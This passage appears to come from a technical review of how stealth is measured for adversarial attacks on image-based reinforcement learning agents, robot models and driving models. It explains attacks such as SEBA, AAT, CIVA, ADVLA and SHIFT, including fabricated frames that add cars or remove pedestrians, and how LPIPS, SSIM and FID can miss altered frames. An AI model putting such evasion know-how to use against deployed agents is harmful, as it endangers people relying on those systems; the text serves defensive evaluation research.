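Damage at a given LPIPS also depends on the agent. Korkmaz applied the same changes to agents trained to withstand small pixel noise. Most of the changes ruined these agents' performance too, and so did a mild brightening that hardly affected ordinary agents. But the blur in BankHeist caused damage of 0.983 to an ordinary agent and only 0.003 to one trained with the method of Zhang and colleagues (2020). LPIPS doesn't take the agent into account, so it can't predict this difference.

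### One pixel budget and many readings

Korkmaz compared changes of different sizes, whereas Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SEBA*, compared nine attacks at a fixed budget of 8/255. The attacks targeted agents that control simulated bodies from camera images. The five tasks, such as walking and reaching, run in the physics simulator MuJoCo. *SEBA*'s own attack trains one network to produce the noise and a second, the discriminator, to distinguish altered frames from unaltered ones. The first network learns to lower the agent's expected reward with frames that the discriminator classifies as unaltered.

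Their visual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017 to judge image generators. FID compares two sets of images in three steps:

1. Run every image through Inception, a network trained to name the objects in photographs, and record 2,048 features for each.
2. For each set, compute the mean of the features (μ) and the matrix of their variances and covariances (Σ).
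3. Treat both sets as bell-shaped distributions and compute the squared Fréchet distance between them.

The formula is

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the feature has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in the true frames, and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 in the altered frames, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. Two sets with the same means and covariances score 0, and there is no upper limit.

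For the MuJoCo experiments, the table gives one FID per attack and the agent's reward in two of the tasks. PGD and C&W are standard noise attacks from image classification that use the agent's internal gradients. SimBA and Square search by trial and error. The next four rows show attacks designed for reinforcement learning.

| Attack at 8/255 | FID | Reward in Walker Walk | Reward in Reacher Hard |
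|---|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 944 | 871 |
| Square | 118.0 | 752 | 871 |
| C&W | 111.0 | 439 | 332 |
| PGD | 109.4 | 343 | 232 |
| SimBA | 78.1 | 69 | 2.7 |
| Critic-based | 115.5 | 231 | 214 |
| MAD | 106.3 | 150 | 26 |
| PA-AD | 97.6 | 324 | 45 |
| OPTIMAL | 93.0 | 631 | 593 |
| SEBA | 62.4 | 36 | 0.3 |
| SEBA without the discriminator | 97.2 | 23 | 0.3 |

The highest FID is nearly double the lowest, although no attack could change a pixel by more than eight levels. The budget alone is therefore of little use for judging how far a set of altered frames departs from normal ones. A higher FID also didn't go with more damage, since Square had the highest FID and didn't affect the reaching task, while SEBA had the lowest and severely disrupted both tasks.

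Removing the discriminator raised FID from 62 to 97 but made little difference to the damage. Removing either of two other components changed FID by less than two points, so retraining alone probably doesn't explain the rise. FID uses Inception, which is a separate network from the discriminator, so the result is less circular than a low LPIPS from an attack that minimised LPIPS. Two attacks with the same budget and nearly the same effect can therefore look quite different, at least as measured by FID.

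The three Atari games in the study show more of a trade-off. SEBA again had the lowest FID, 81.7, and reduced the Pong score from 21 to 3. PA-AD, which had full access to the agent, reduced it to −21 with an FID of 102.4.

### What a set of frames hides

FID is computed over a collection of frames, so it can't be used to judge whether a particular frame is suspicious. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1. If an attacker shifts it by 10 in every frame, the distance for that feature is 100. If the attacker shifts it by 10 in only one frame out of 1,000, the distance is about 0.0025. An altered frame is equally strange in both cases, and one at a crosswalk may be enough to cause an accident.

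FID doesn't depend on the order of the frames either. An attacker could show the agent a full episode of genuine frames in a random order and get an FID of 0. The car would then see pedestrians appear and vanish at every step, and the pictures wouldn't match the road ahead. Delaying the camera feed by ten frames would also have almost no effect on FID, because nearly all the frames in the two sets would be the same.

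FID also depends on where the two sets of frames come from. Huang, Jin and colleagues compare the distributions of clean and adversarial frames. If the clean frames come from successful episodes and the altered ones from episodes under attack, FID also reflects the attack's effect on the agent, since a walker that has fallen over looks different from one that is walking. This would normally raise the FID of the most damaging attacks. SEBA had the lowest FID despite causing the most damage in almost every task, so this effect can't explain its low score.

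The size of the values is harder to interpret. FID computed from finite samples is above 0 even for two sets of ordinary frames, and it tends to rise as the sets get smaller. The published tables give no FID between two clean sets, so a reader can't tell how much of the 62 points is due to the attack. Inception was also trained on photographs, and a rendered stick figure of 84 by 84 pixels is as far from its training data as Atari frames are from the training data of LPIPS.

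### Error and SSIM on sample frames

He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, set an L2 budget instead of a per-pixel limit. Their attack, AAT, uses a transformer, a network that processes sequences, to choose each perturbation based on the earlier ones. The budget is 1.5 for Atari games and the DeepMind Control Suite's simulated bodies, and 2.0 for a football simulator. According to the paper, these limits keep the changes imperceptible to the human eye.

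On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 1.5 is not obviously small. Erasing the ball from the example frame is a change with an L2 norm of 1.70, so an attacker who spent the whole budget on that frame could remove 88% of the ball's contrast. If the budget covers a stack of four equally altered frames, the attacker could still remove 44% in each. Spread evenly over one frame, the same budget allows a change of about 4.5 brightness levels per pixel, which would be much harder to see.

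In Pong, AAT reduced a DQN agent's score from 19.8 to −21.0, and a simple one-step noise attack reduced it to −20.3. Since the damage was so similar, readers have to compare the images to judge which attack is stealthier. He and colleagues show sample frames from Pong and Chopper Command under six attacks, with the mean squared error and SSIM of each. They conclude that AAT needs the smallest perturbations, while the one-step attack leaves obvious noise.

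Squared error and SSIM don't always agree on these frames. AdvRL-GAN, an attack built on a generative network, had a large squared error but a high SSIM, and He and colleagues describe its changes as natural. They also consider another attack, EDGE, well hidden despite a much higher squared error. Their visual judgments are thus closer to SSIM than to squared error.

AAT's error is low partly because its training minimises the L2 norm of the perturbation, and therefore the squared error, as well as the agent's performance. SSIM is a more independent check because the training doesn't use it. But sample frames don't show how visible the attack is over a whole episode, especially when the agent is hardest to mislead.

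AAT's main feature is that it correlates successive perturbations, which might also make them flicker less. He et al. test this feature by measuring how much reward the agent loses, so their results don't show whether the sequence looks any smoother.

They also tried a median filter as a defence. A DQN agent that saw filtered Pong frames still scored 18.2 without an attack, which seems to conflict with Korkmaz's finding, since Korkmaz's filter reduced an ordinary agent's score to −21. The filter's size, the stage at which it is applied and the agent's training could each explain the difference. Against AAT, the filter raised the agent's score from −21.0 to 3.0.

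### Agents with a learned world model

DreamerV3, the agent in *CIVA*, acts on an internal state that summarises what it has seen, and it updates this state with each new image. A single disturbed frame may therefore have little effect, which gives an attacker a reason to use perturbations that persist across frames.

The CIVA attack first collects 600 perturbations that lower the agent's estimate of its future reward. It extracts 32 basic patterns from these, remixes them at every step and smooths the mixture over time. The experiments covered Pong, the survival game Crafter and a walking task, with colour frames of 64 by 64 pixels and a perturbation budget of 24/255. The attacks began at step 200.

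*CIVA* reports two visual measures for all six attacks. The first is SSIM, computed channel by channel and averaged only over the steps under attack, so clean frames don't raise the average. The second is the average change in the perturbation from one step to the next, given here in brightness levels out of 255. Because the budget lets each pixel be at most 24 levels too dark or too bright, this average can't exceed 48.

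| Attack at 24/255 | SSIM in Pong | Change per step in Pong | Reward lost in Pong | SSIM in Crafter | Change per step in Crafter | Reward lost in Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.864 | 4.4 | 67% | 0.874 | 6.3 | 20% |
| UAP-RL | 0.344 | 0 | 14% | 0.527 | 0 | 30% |
| PA-AD | 0.697 | 4.0 | 19% | 0.478 | 8.1 | 20% |
| Illusory, image version | 0.599 | 9.6 | 24% | 0.495 | 20.0 | 20% |
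| DAPGD | 0.719 | 17.2 | 10% | 0.529 | 33.6 | 10% |
| CIVA | 0.566 | 0.4 | 86% | 0.970 | 0.3 | 30% |

At a single budget, SSIM ranged from 0.344 to 0.970. The attacks also rank differently on SSIM and flicker. UAP-RL, the method of Tekgul and colleagues, can't flicker because it adds one fixed pattern to every frame, but it had the lowest SSIM in Pong. MAD had the highest SSIM in Pong, but its perturbation changed by more than four levels at each step. *CIVA* claims a good balance of strength and stealth. The Crafter results support this claim better than the Pong results, where four of the other five attacks had a higher SSIM.

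DAPGD is an extreme case, with an average change of 33.6 levels between steps in Crafter. A new random pattern of full strength at every step would change by 24 levels on average, because about half of the pixels would keep their sign. DAPGD's higher average shows that its pixels tended to reverse sign from one step to the next. A viewer would probably notice this flicker before any defect in a single frame, and SSIM doesn't measure it.

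Tests on the walking task confirm that the measures are largely independent. Without smoothing, CIVA's perturbation changed by 1.75 levels per step instead of 0.65, but SSIM fell only from 0.710 to 0.675. An attack that used the agent's value estimate directly, without the 32 patterns or the smoothing, had a much better SSIM of 0.908, but its perturbation changed by 3.2 levels per step. It also reduced the agent's reward by only half as much.

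The image version of the illusory attack had an SSIM below 0.6 in all three tasks, despite its penalty on L2 or LPIPS distance. A penalty affects the result only if its weight is large enough relative to the damage term, so an LPIPS term in an attack's objective is no evidence that the frames look normal. *CIVA* reports no LPIPS values to settle this. The printed formula also seems to have a sign error, because following it literally would steer the agent towards better actions.

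Small differences in reward between these attacks deserve little weight. Each figure is supposed to be an average over five episodes, but all six average Pong scores under attack are whole numbers, which would be a rare coincidence. In Crafter, the rewards under most of the attacks are within one point of each other.

### Robots and driving models

Recent attacks target larger models that combine images and language, such as OpenVLA, which takes a camera image and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot arm. *ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) attacked OpenVLA in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as moving household objects. The attack used a budget of 4/255 and six rounds of optimisation per frame, and it made the robot fail in nearly every attempt. The robot failed in 23.5% of attempts without an attack and in about 25% with random noise of the same size, so the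 attack worked because of the noise's pattern rather than its strength.

*ADVLA* supports its claim of stealth with the perturbation budget and sample pictures, and doesn't report SSIM, LPIPS or FID. One version of the attack changes only the tenth of the image where the model's attention is highest, usually around the robot arm. Zhang, Tao and colleagues describe this version as almost imperceptible and noise over the whole image as perceptible. The budget doesn't reflect this difference, because both versions have the same limit of 4/255 per pixel. An L2 norm would reflect it, because changing only a tenth of the pixels by the same amount reduces the norm to about a third.

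The perturbations in the sample pictures are amplified for display, so the pictures show where the noise lies but not how visible it would be at its real strength. The attack also computes new noise for every frame, so the noise may flicker on the arm. Neither a per-frame budget nor a still picture would reveal this flicker.

Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026) report SSIM in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*. They attack models that describe driving videos but don't steer a car. Their attack, STCA, first adds noise of up to 32/255 to detected objects such as cars and pedestrians, then adds up to 16/255 where those objects move.

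On 800 videos from the BDD100K collection, mean SSIM was 0.93 after the first stage and 0.82 after the second. The share of successful attacks on Video-LLaVA rose from 32.6% to 71%. For Dolphins, a model specialised in driving, the share stayed at about 46%, so the second stage made the video visibly worse without making the attack more successful. On 85 scenes from another collection, nuScenes, the final SSIM was 0.79. The paper gives two values for the first stage on these scenes, 0.89 in the text and 0.98 in a table.

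A mean of 0.82 doesn't support Bin Jahlan and colleagues' inference from these scores that people won't perceive the attack, because *Understanding SSIM* puts the usual threshold for indistinguishable images at 0.99. The parts of the image that the attack leaves unchanged also inflate the first-stage score of 0.93. If objects fill a tenth of the frame and the local SSIM on them drops to 0.3, the mean is still 0.93, even though those objects are where a driver would look.

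The measure of success is also loose. An attack counts as successful if the descriptions of the original and altered videos share less than half of their combined distinct words. Two descriptions of ten different words each that have six in common share 6 of 14 distinct words, or 0.43, so a harmless rephrasing could count as a change of meaning. Comparing two descriptions of the same clean video would show how often that happens, but the published tests compare only the original with the altered version.

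In August 2026, *Hidden in Plain Sight* reported an attack on OpenVLA that used a natural-looking printed patch. The attack also drove a real robot arm to a chosen position. To show how natural the patch looks, the paper pictures it beside the patches of other attacks. An ordinary, unoptimised patch raised the failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%, so part of the damage from a visible patch may come from having an unfamiliar object in view. Faint noise doesn't add such an object.

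### Readings that share no scale

Four of these studies attacked agents playing Pong. Even so, their visual readings can't be put in order.

| Study | Agent | Attack and limit | Pong score under attack | Visual reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korkmaz | Double DQN | Noise, size not listed | −20.8 | LPIPS 0.613 |
| Korkmaz | Double DQN | Perspective change, corners move up to 3 pixels | −20.9 | LPIPS 0.014 |
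| Huang, Jin and colleagues | Rainbow, another relative of DQN | SEBA, 8/255 | 3 | FID 81.7 over three games |
| He and colleagues | DQN | AAT, L2 of 1.5 | −21.0 | Squared error and SSIM of sample frames |
| *CIVA* | DreamerV3 | CIVA, 24/255 | 3 | Mean SSIM 0.566 |

SEBA and CIVA both reduced the score to 3, but the table doesn't show which attack a person would notice sooner. CIVA had three times the budget, and an FID of 81.7 can't be converted to an SSIM value. The attacks also targeted different agents, and an agent that is harder to mislead may require a more visible attack.

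Two papers could report different SSIM values for the same noise if one computes SSIM on the original image and the other on the reduced one. Atari frames are usually reduced from 210 by 160 pixels to 84 by 84, which merges nearly five pixels into one. If the reduction averages those pixels, random noise of ±15/255 shrinks to about 7/255. On a flat background, the local SSIM is about 0.2 in the original frame and 0.55 in the reduced one.

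Colour has a similar effect. If the noise differs between the red, green and blue channels, converting the frame to grey averages it down to about two thirds of its strength. For noise of ±15/255 on a flat background, SSIM is about 0.2 when computed channel by channel, as in *CIVA*, and 0.37 on the grey version. L2, by contrast, is larger in colour, because three channels have √3 times the norm of one grey channel with equally strong noise.

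The scene affects the scores even when the program, resolution and budget stay the same. CIVA's SSIM, for example, is 0.566 in Pong and 0.970 in Crafter. If papers published pairs of true and altered frames, anyone could compute all the measures at one resolution and in one colour format, which would remove most of these obstacles to comparison.

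## Experiments with added, moved or removed objects

An attacker can also redraw part of the scene an agent sees, for example by adding a car or removing a pedestrian from a crosswalk. In Freeway, Sun and colleagues compared their two SHIFT attacks, which redraw scenes in this way, with attacks that add noise or change the whole image.

A diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image over several steps, generates each altered frame. It has learned from normal play which frame usually follows the last four frames and actions. The attack steers the model towards frames that lead the agent to a harmful action and that an autoencoder can copy accurately. SHIFT-O bases each altered frame on the true history, while SHIFT-I bases it on the frames the agent has already received.

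In one published Freeway example, SHIFT-O adds a car and the chicken slows down. In another, SHIFT-I shows a clear lane where the real game has a car, and the chicken walks into the car.

### The Freeway readings

The agent in this comparison, DP-DQN, cleans each frame with its own diffusion model before acting. The attacks altered every frame. PGD and PA-AD are noise attacks.

| Attack | Return | Deviation rate | Reconstruction error | Wasserstein-1 (thousandths) | SSIM | LPIPS |
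|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% | 3.45 | 0.81 ± 0.1 | 0.9972 | 0.0018 |
| PA-AD, 1/255 | 30.8 | 6.5% | 3.47 | 0.82 ± 0.2 | 0.9957 | 0.0027 |
| PGD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% | 4.36 | 1.63 ± 1.1 | 0.7461 | 0.1669 |
| PA-AD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% | 6.06 | 1.34 ± 0.5 | 0.5891 | 0.2368 |
| Rotation by one degree | 27.2 | 26.9% | 6.41 | 0.80 ± 0.2 | 0.8237 | 0.0351 |
| Shift by one pixel | 26.8 | 22.1% | 9.32 | 0.80 ± 0.2 | 0.6045 | 0.0741 |
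| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% | 1.02 | 0.89 ± 0.3 | 0.9990 | 0.0008 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% | 1.05 | 0.84 ± 0.2 | 0.9904 | 0.0175 |

SHIFT-O changes the frames less than noise of a single brightness level does, as measured by both SSIM and LPIPS. Shifting the picture by one pixel keeps the cars' relative positions the same, but it lowers SSIM from a perfect score by about 400 times as much as SHIFT-O does, and its LPIPS is 93 times as high.

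SHIFT-I scores worse than the faint noise on both measures. Its SSIM is still just above 0.99, the usual threshold for calling images indistinguishable, even though the agent is reacting to an invented game. The SSIM stays high because the same road fills most of the screen in the real and invented versions, and averaging over the image gives little weight to the cars and the chicken.

Ranking the attacks by returns nearly reverses the order, with the SHIFT attacks doing the most damage. This is partly because the defence can remove faint noise. In Pong, noise of 1/255 took an undefended agent from 21 to −21, but the agent still scored 20.8 when the DMBP defence cleaned its frames. SHIFT-O reduced the defended agent's score to −12.3 and SHIFT-I to −20.0. The Freeway comparison also lacks DP-DQN's score without an attack, so the defence itself may account for part of the 4.1-point gap between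 an undefended agent's 34.1 and DP-DQN's 30.0 under faint noise.

### What an average over the episode conceals

The average LPIPS for SHIFT-O is 0.0008, with a spread of 0.0014. LPIPS can't fall below zero, so a spread larger than the average means the readings are very uneven. For example, the average and spread would match these figures if a quarter of the frames had an LPIPS of 0.0032 and the rest were unchanged, and the altered frames would then score worse than the faint noise.

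This calculation assumes that the spread describes differences between frames. According to the caption of an appendix table, the visual measures come from one randomly sampled episode, which supports that assumption. One episode per attack is also little data for ranking attacks whose averages are so close.

SHIFT-O's SSIM results cast doubt on how often it added a whole car. Suppose a car in the reduced frame is a block of 4 by 4 pixels, 0.3 brighter than the road. With the 7-by-7 windows used earlier, adding it to a plain stretch of road gives a mean SSIM of about 0.985, which is fifteen times as far from 1 as SHIFT-O's average. If the published spread of 0.0014 again describes differences between frames, fewer than 2% of the frames can have had an SSIM that low.

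In most frames, SHIFT-O probably changed something smaller or fainter than a whole car, or hardly anything. Moving a car by one pixel might be enough to alter the agent's action. The pictures with a complete extra car may show the more dramatic changes, and one of those frames could well have a worse SSIM than faint noise. The comparison shows that an attack that adds objects can have better average scores than faint noise over an episode, but it doesn't give the scores for the frame with the added object. Publishing the lowest SSIM and the highest LPIPS beside the averages would show how large the changes are in the worst frames.

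Image size matters here too. In the 1,280 by 720 pixel camera image discussed earlier, removing the pedestrian lowers the mean SSIM by less than 0.002. The altered frame would therefore score higher than the faint noise, which scored 0.9972, even if no unaltered frames were counted.

Sun and colleagues also measured returns in three other Atari games, in the shooting game Doom and in the driving simulator AirSim, but they published the full set of visual measurements only for Freeway. Freeway suits SHIFT because its background never moves and its objects are small. In AirSim the view moves with the car, so a fabricated driving sequence would change most of the image. SHIFT-I is therefore unlikely to match its Freeway SSIM of 0.9904 in the crosswalk scene that Sun and colleagues use to introduce the attack.

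### The Wasserstein readings

Rotation, the one-pixel shift and both noise attacks at 1/255 have lower Wasserstein distances between consecutive frames than either SHIFT attack. This contradicts the claim in the paper's main text that both SHIFT attacks are stealthier than the earlier attacks on every measure. The paper's next sentences, which describe SHIFT as comparable to faint noise in history alignment and trajectory faithfulness, are closer to the evidence.

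The averages for these weak attacks differ by at most 0.09. This is smaller than the spreads, but the differences could still be real, depending on what the spreads describe. If they describe 1,000 independent frames from one episode, the uncertainty of each average is only about 0.01, and the order could be real for that episode. If they describe ten runs, the uncertainty for SHIFT-O is about 0.1, as large as the largest difference. Either way, the data don't establish that SHIFT-I is smoother than SHIFT-O in general.

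The comparison includes no distance for unaltered frames, but the whole-image changes allow a rough estimate. Rotating, shifting, brightening or blurring every frame in the same way barely changes the cars' motion. All four changes have distances between 0.80 and 0.83, which suggests that the distance for normal play is close to 0.8. SHIFT-O's distance would then be about 0.09 above normal and SHIFT-I's about 0.04 above. SHIFT-O would be expected to have the larger distance if its objects appear and vanish abruptly, though one sampled episode is weak evidence.

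The appendix caption names the previous true frame, which may be a mistake because the prose beside it agrees with the main text. However, the distance for the one-pixel shift, which depends on the choice of frame, is 0.80 in the main text and 0.83 in the appendix, which leaves some doubt about whether the caption is wrong.

### A reconstruction error that looks too good

SHIFT's reconstruction errors of 1.02 and 1.05 are less than a third of the error for faint noise. However, the attack is designed to lower this error, so the attacker can influence the measurement. In the paper's tests, adding the adjustment that lowers the error reduced it considerably, while steering the agent harder raised both the error and the deviation rate.

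The size of the drop is suspicious as well. A budget of 1/255 limits the L2 change to 84/255 = 0.33, so noise this faint should barely affect the error, and unaltered frames should have an error close to 3.45. The result for stronger noise fits this estimate. Noise that changes every pixel by 15/255 has an L2 norm of 4.94. If the two errors are unrelated, they combine to √(3.45² + 4.94²) = 6.03, close to the 6.06 that PA-AD scored at that budget.

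If the estimate is right, the autoencoder reconstructed SHIFT's frames about three times as accurately as genuine ones. That would make SHIFT's frames unusual rather than realistic, and a check for unusually low errors could flag them.

The low error is also hard to reconcile with SHIFT-O's SSIM. For the error to fall from about 3.4 to 1.0, the L2 changes in the frame and in the autoencoder's copy of it must add up to at least 2.4. Erasing the ball from the example frame changes the frame by only 1.70. Perhaps the attack finds tiny changes to the frame that cause large changes in the autoencoder's copy, or the errors for SHIFT and for the other attacks came from programs with different brightness scales. Measuring the error for unaltered frames with the same program would show which explanation is right.

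### Whether the readings support the trilemma

Sun and colleagues cite these results as support for their trilemma because no attack is best on all the measures. This is a much weaker finding than the trilemma, which is the claim that current attacks achieve only two of the three properties. With eleven attacks compared on several measures, it would be surprising if one came first on all of them.

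A proper test would need to show that each attack fails on the property it is supposed to lack. The nearest available measure of semantic change is the deviation rate, which is higher for rotation (26.9%) than for SHIFT-O (22.8%), although Sun and colleagues count rotation among the changes that barely alter the meaning. SHIFT-O should do clearly worse than faint noise on history alignment, but the distances are 0.89 for SHIFT-O and 0.81 for faint noise. SHIFT-I should fail on trajectory faithfulness, but its SSIM would meet the usual threshold for indistinguishable images.

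The measures are probably too blunt to detect the failures of the two SHIFT attacks, since by these readings both would pass all three tests. The pictures support the trilemma better than the numbers do, because a reader can see that SHIFT-O's extra car is absent from earlier frames and that the lane SHIFT-I shows as empty is occupied in the game.

### Counting changed actions

A measure that detects semantic change has to use something other than the average difference between pixels or features. Several candidates are easy to compare in a simplified version of the crosswalk example, where the drive ends after one decision. The reward is 1 for driving over an empty crosswalk, 0.5 for braking and 0 for hitting a pedestrian.

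If the attacker removes a pedestrian from the images and a car drives on instead of braking, that step counts as one deviation in the deviation rate, the same as if the agent had hesitated for one step on an empty road.

The Freeway results show that the number of changed actions is a poor guide to harm. The one-pixel shift changed 22.1% of the actions and left a return of 26.8, while SHIFT-O changed 22.8% and left a return of 21.8. Steering more frames can even do less damage, as when DP-DQN scored 10.6 with SHIFT-I steering every frame but 7.4 with it steering only a quarter of them.

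Agents with continuous controls, such as steering angle, almost never repeat an action exactly, so counting changed actions is of little use. *CIVA* instead reports the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's action probabilities on the true and altered frames. The table gives this divergence for the walking task and includes two variants of the CIVA attack.

| Attack on the walking agent | Divergence between actions | Reward lost |
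|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.753 | 1.8% |
| DAPGD | 0.775 | 18.8% |
| CIVA without smoothing | 0.798 | 26.8% |
| CIVA aimed at the next reward only | 1.054 | 4.8% |
| CIVA | 1.130 | 26.1% |
| PA-AD | 1.350 | 17.4% |

MAD and DAPGD changed the agent's behaviour by nearly the same amount, but DAPGD reduced its reward by ten times as much. PA-AD changed the behaviour most but ranked only fourth in damage. The divergence can also rise when the chosen action stays the same. *CIVA* shows an example from Pong, in which the illusory attack changed the agent's preferences among actions but not its top choice.

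### Loss of action value

The loss of action value from the first crosswalk example measures how much each wrong action reduces what the agent earns. In the reduced crosswalk, the agent should brake, which earns 0.5. If it drives on because the pedestrian is missing from the frame, it earns 0, so the loss is 0.5. Hesitating on an empty road would give a loss of 0 if it didn't reduce what the agent earned.

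A standard identity links this measure to the return. If Q describes the agent's own policy without an attack, the expected discounted sum of the losses over an attacked episode equals the total drop in expected return. The measure therefore shows at which frames the damage occurred, which the return alone does not.

SHIFT steers each altered frame towards a low Q(s, π(ν(s))), the true value of the action the agent takes when it sees that frame. Because SHIFT already computes this value, Sun and colleagues could have reported the loss in value for every altered frame alongside its SSIM. They report the return and the deviation rate instead.

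The main weakness is that Q is usually a neural network's estimate, which is least reliable in situations the agent rarely met during training. A successful attack tends to drive the agent into such situations. An error of a few points in Q can be larger than the true loss at an ordinary step.

Loss of action value also measures the harm an attack does, not whether it changes the meaning of the image. Noise that makes the car drive on causes the same loss of 0.5 as removing the pedestrian, although the noisy frame still shows the pedestrian. If the agent happens to brake anyway, removing the pedestrian causes no loss.

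### Object positions

Comparing lists of objects is a more direct way to find out what has changed in the picture. The simulator can supply the true position of every object. An object detector, a program that finds and labels things in an image, has to supply the list for the altered frame, since the false scene exists only as a picture. A simple score pairs the objects of the same kind and adds up how far each has moved:

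D = min [Σ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖ + c · u],

where xᵢ and yⱼ are the positions of paired objects in the true and altered frames, u is the number of objects left without a partner, and c is a fixed charge for each of them. The minimum runs over all ways of pairing the objects.

Suppose a Freeway frame has ten cars and c is 20 pixels. If SHIFT-O only adds an eleventh car, the ten original cars pair up at distance 0 and the new one stays unpaired, so D is 20. Noise that leaves every car recognisable gives a D of 0. The one-pixel shift gives 10 for the cars, because each moves by one pixel, but subtracting the common movement first reduces this to 0. SSIM ranks these changes in the reverse order.

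Sun and colleagues give two examples of changes that this score could measure. One is the added car, and the other is moving the ball in Pong while leaving the other elements in place. They don't publish object positions. Counting the frames with an added or missing car would also show how often SHIFT-O inserted a whole car.

The detector can make mistakes, and noise designed to fool the agent may also fool the detector, which may then report that a pedestrian has vanished although any person could still see one. The list also covers only the categories that the detector can recognise, so a detector that labels traffic lights without their colour would miss a change from red to green. The charge c is also arbitrary. Removing a parked car adds the same charge as removing a pedestrian unless somebody decides in advance which objects matter.

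### Distances based on consequences

Bisimulation metrics compare two situations by the rewards and next situations that each action would bring, so they don't need a hand-made list of important objects. The idea comes from computer science, where two processes are bisimilar if no test of their behaviour can distinguish them. For an agent, two situations are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to bisimilar situations with the same probabilities.

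This condition is too strict for practical use. Two situations that lead to the same prize with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51 aren't bisimilar, although the difference hardly matters. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, therefore replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance. With rewards scaled to run from 0 to 1, it is

d(s, s′) = maxₐ [c_R |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + c_T W₁(P(s, a), P(s′, a))].

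r is the immediate reward, and P(s, a) is the probability distribution of the next situation after action a. The weights c_R and c_T set the importance of the present and the future. A natural choice is c_R = 1 − γ and c_T = γ, where γ is the discount factor. W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance, applied here to probability moved between situations rather than brightness moved between pixels, with d itself as the distance between situations.

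The distance is defined in terms of itself, so a program computes it in rounds. It starts with a distance of 0 between all situations, then repeatedly applies the formula to every pair. After n rounds, the error is at most c_T to the power n. With c_T = γ = 0.9, 44 rounds are enough to bring the error below 0.01.

In the reduced crosswalk with γ = 0.9, braking earns 0.5 with or without a pedestrian, so it adds nothing to the distance. Driving on earns 1 if the crosswalk is empty and 0 if a pedestrian is there, so the distance between the two scenes is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The missing pedestrian also affects the distance one step earlier, when every action still leads to the crosswalk. The immediate rewards are equal at that point, but the next scenes are 0.1 apart, so the distance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

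Removing a parked car gives a distance of 0 if the car affects no reward and no later event. Adding noise also gives a distance of 0, as long as the noisy frame counts as a picture of the same situation.

Ferns and colleagues proved that the best achievable returns from two situations differ by at most d/c_R, provided that c_T is at least γ. In the example, this limit is 0.1/0.1 = 1, and the actual difference is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Their argument also works for each action separately, so an agent that acts optimally on what it is shown loses at most 2d/c_R from one deceived decision. A limit on pixel differences gives no such guarantee, because a few pixels can make the difference between 0.5 and 0.

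The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that misreads the picture. The table shows how the measures classify four cases in the reduced crosswalk, where a pedestrian is actually present in every case.

| Altered frame and response | Action changed | Loss of action value | Objects changed | Bisimulation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian removed, agent drives on | Yes | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Pedestrian removed, agent brakes anyway | No | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
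| Faint noise, agent drives on | Yes | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Parked car removed, agent brakes | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The loss of action value and the bisimulation distance together identify the important cases, although no single column separates all four. When action value is lost, a distance of 0 means that the agent has misread a frame whose task-relevant content is intact, while a positive distance means that the frame itself contains false information about the task.

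### The difficulty of computing them

Exact bisimulation distances are practical only for small problems. Each round requires solving a transport problem for every action and every pair of situations. The total work grows slightly faster than the fourth power of the number of situations, so ten times as many situations take more than 10,000 times as long. Ferns and colleagues demonstrated the metric on a grid of 25 cells.

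They also tried a version based on total variation, which ran between 100 and 10,000 times faster. With a high discount factor it was too coarse, because it jumped from treating nearly all cells as different to grouping them all together. *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (2024) offers a faster method that treats the whole metric as a transport distance, rather than using transport only inside each round.

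Screen images still present far too many possibilities to list, so researchers train a neural network to place frames in a space where distances approximate the metric. Many use a policy-based version that follows only the agent's own actions:

d(x, y) = c_R |r(x) − r(y)| + c_T W₁(P(x), P(y)),

where r and P now describe what happens when the agent follows its policy. This avoids comparing actions that the agent would never take, but it is a risky choice for judging attacks.

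Suppose an obstacle blocks either the left or the right lane, and the agent always picks the free one and earns 1. The reward is the same in both situations and the drive then ends, so the policy-based distance between them is 0. But an attacker who mirrors the image sends the car into the obstacle every time. Ferns and colleagues' version of the distance gives 0.1, because it compares what each action would earn in the two situations. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the general point that the usual policy-based metric misses some differences, and it redefines the reward part to separate such cases.

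Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, prove that the original metric gives a distance of 0 to two observations that differ only in distractions, such as a changed background. Their proof assumes that the distractions develop independently of the task. An attacker's noise breaks this assumption because it depends on the current frame. For the policy-based version, they also require a policy that ignores the distractions. A noise attack succeeds only if the agent's policy reacts to the noise, so the guarantee does not cover successful noise attacks.

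Learned distances are also hard to estimate. Luo and colleagues compared five methods in 370 task configurations and measured how well each network filtered out distractions. Training the network with the distance objective alone brought only a marginal benefit. Much of the success of one leading method came instead from predicting the next internal state and normalising the features. Grey videos playing in the background added little difficulty, but independent Gaussian noise on the pixels remained a challenge.

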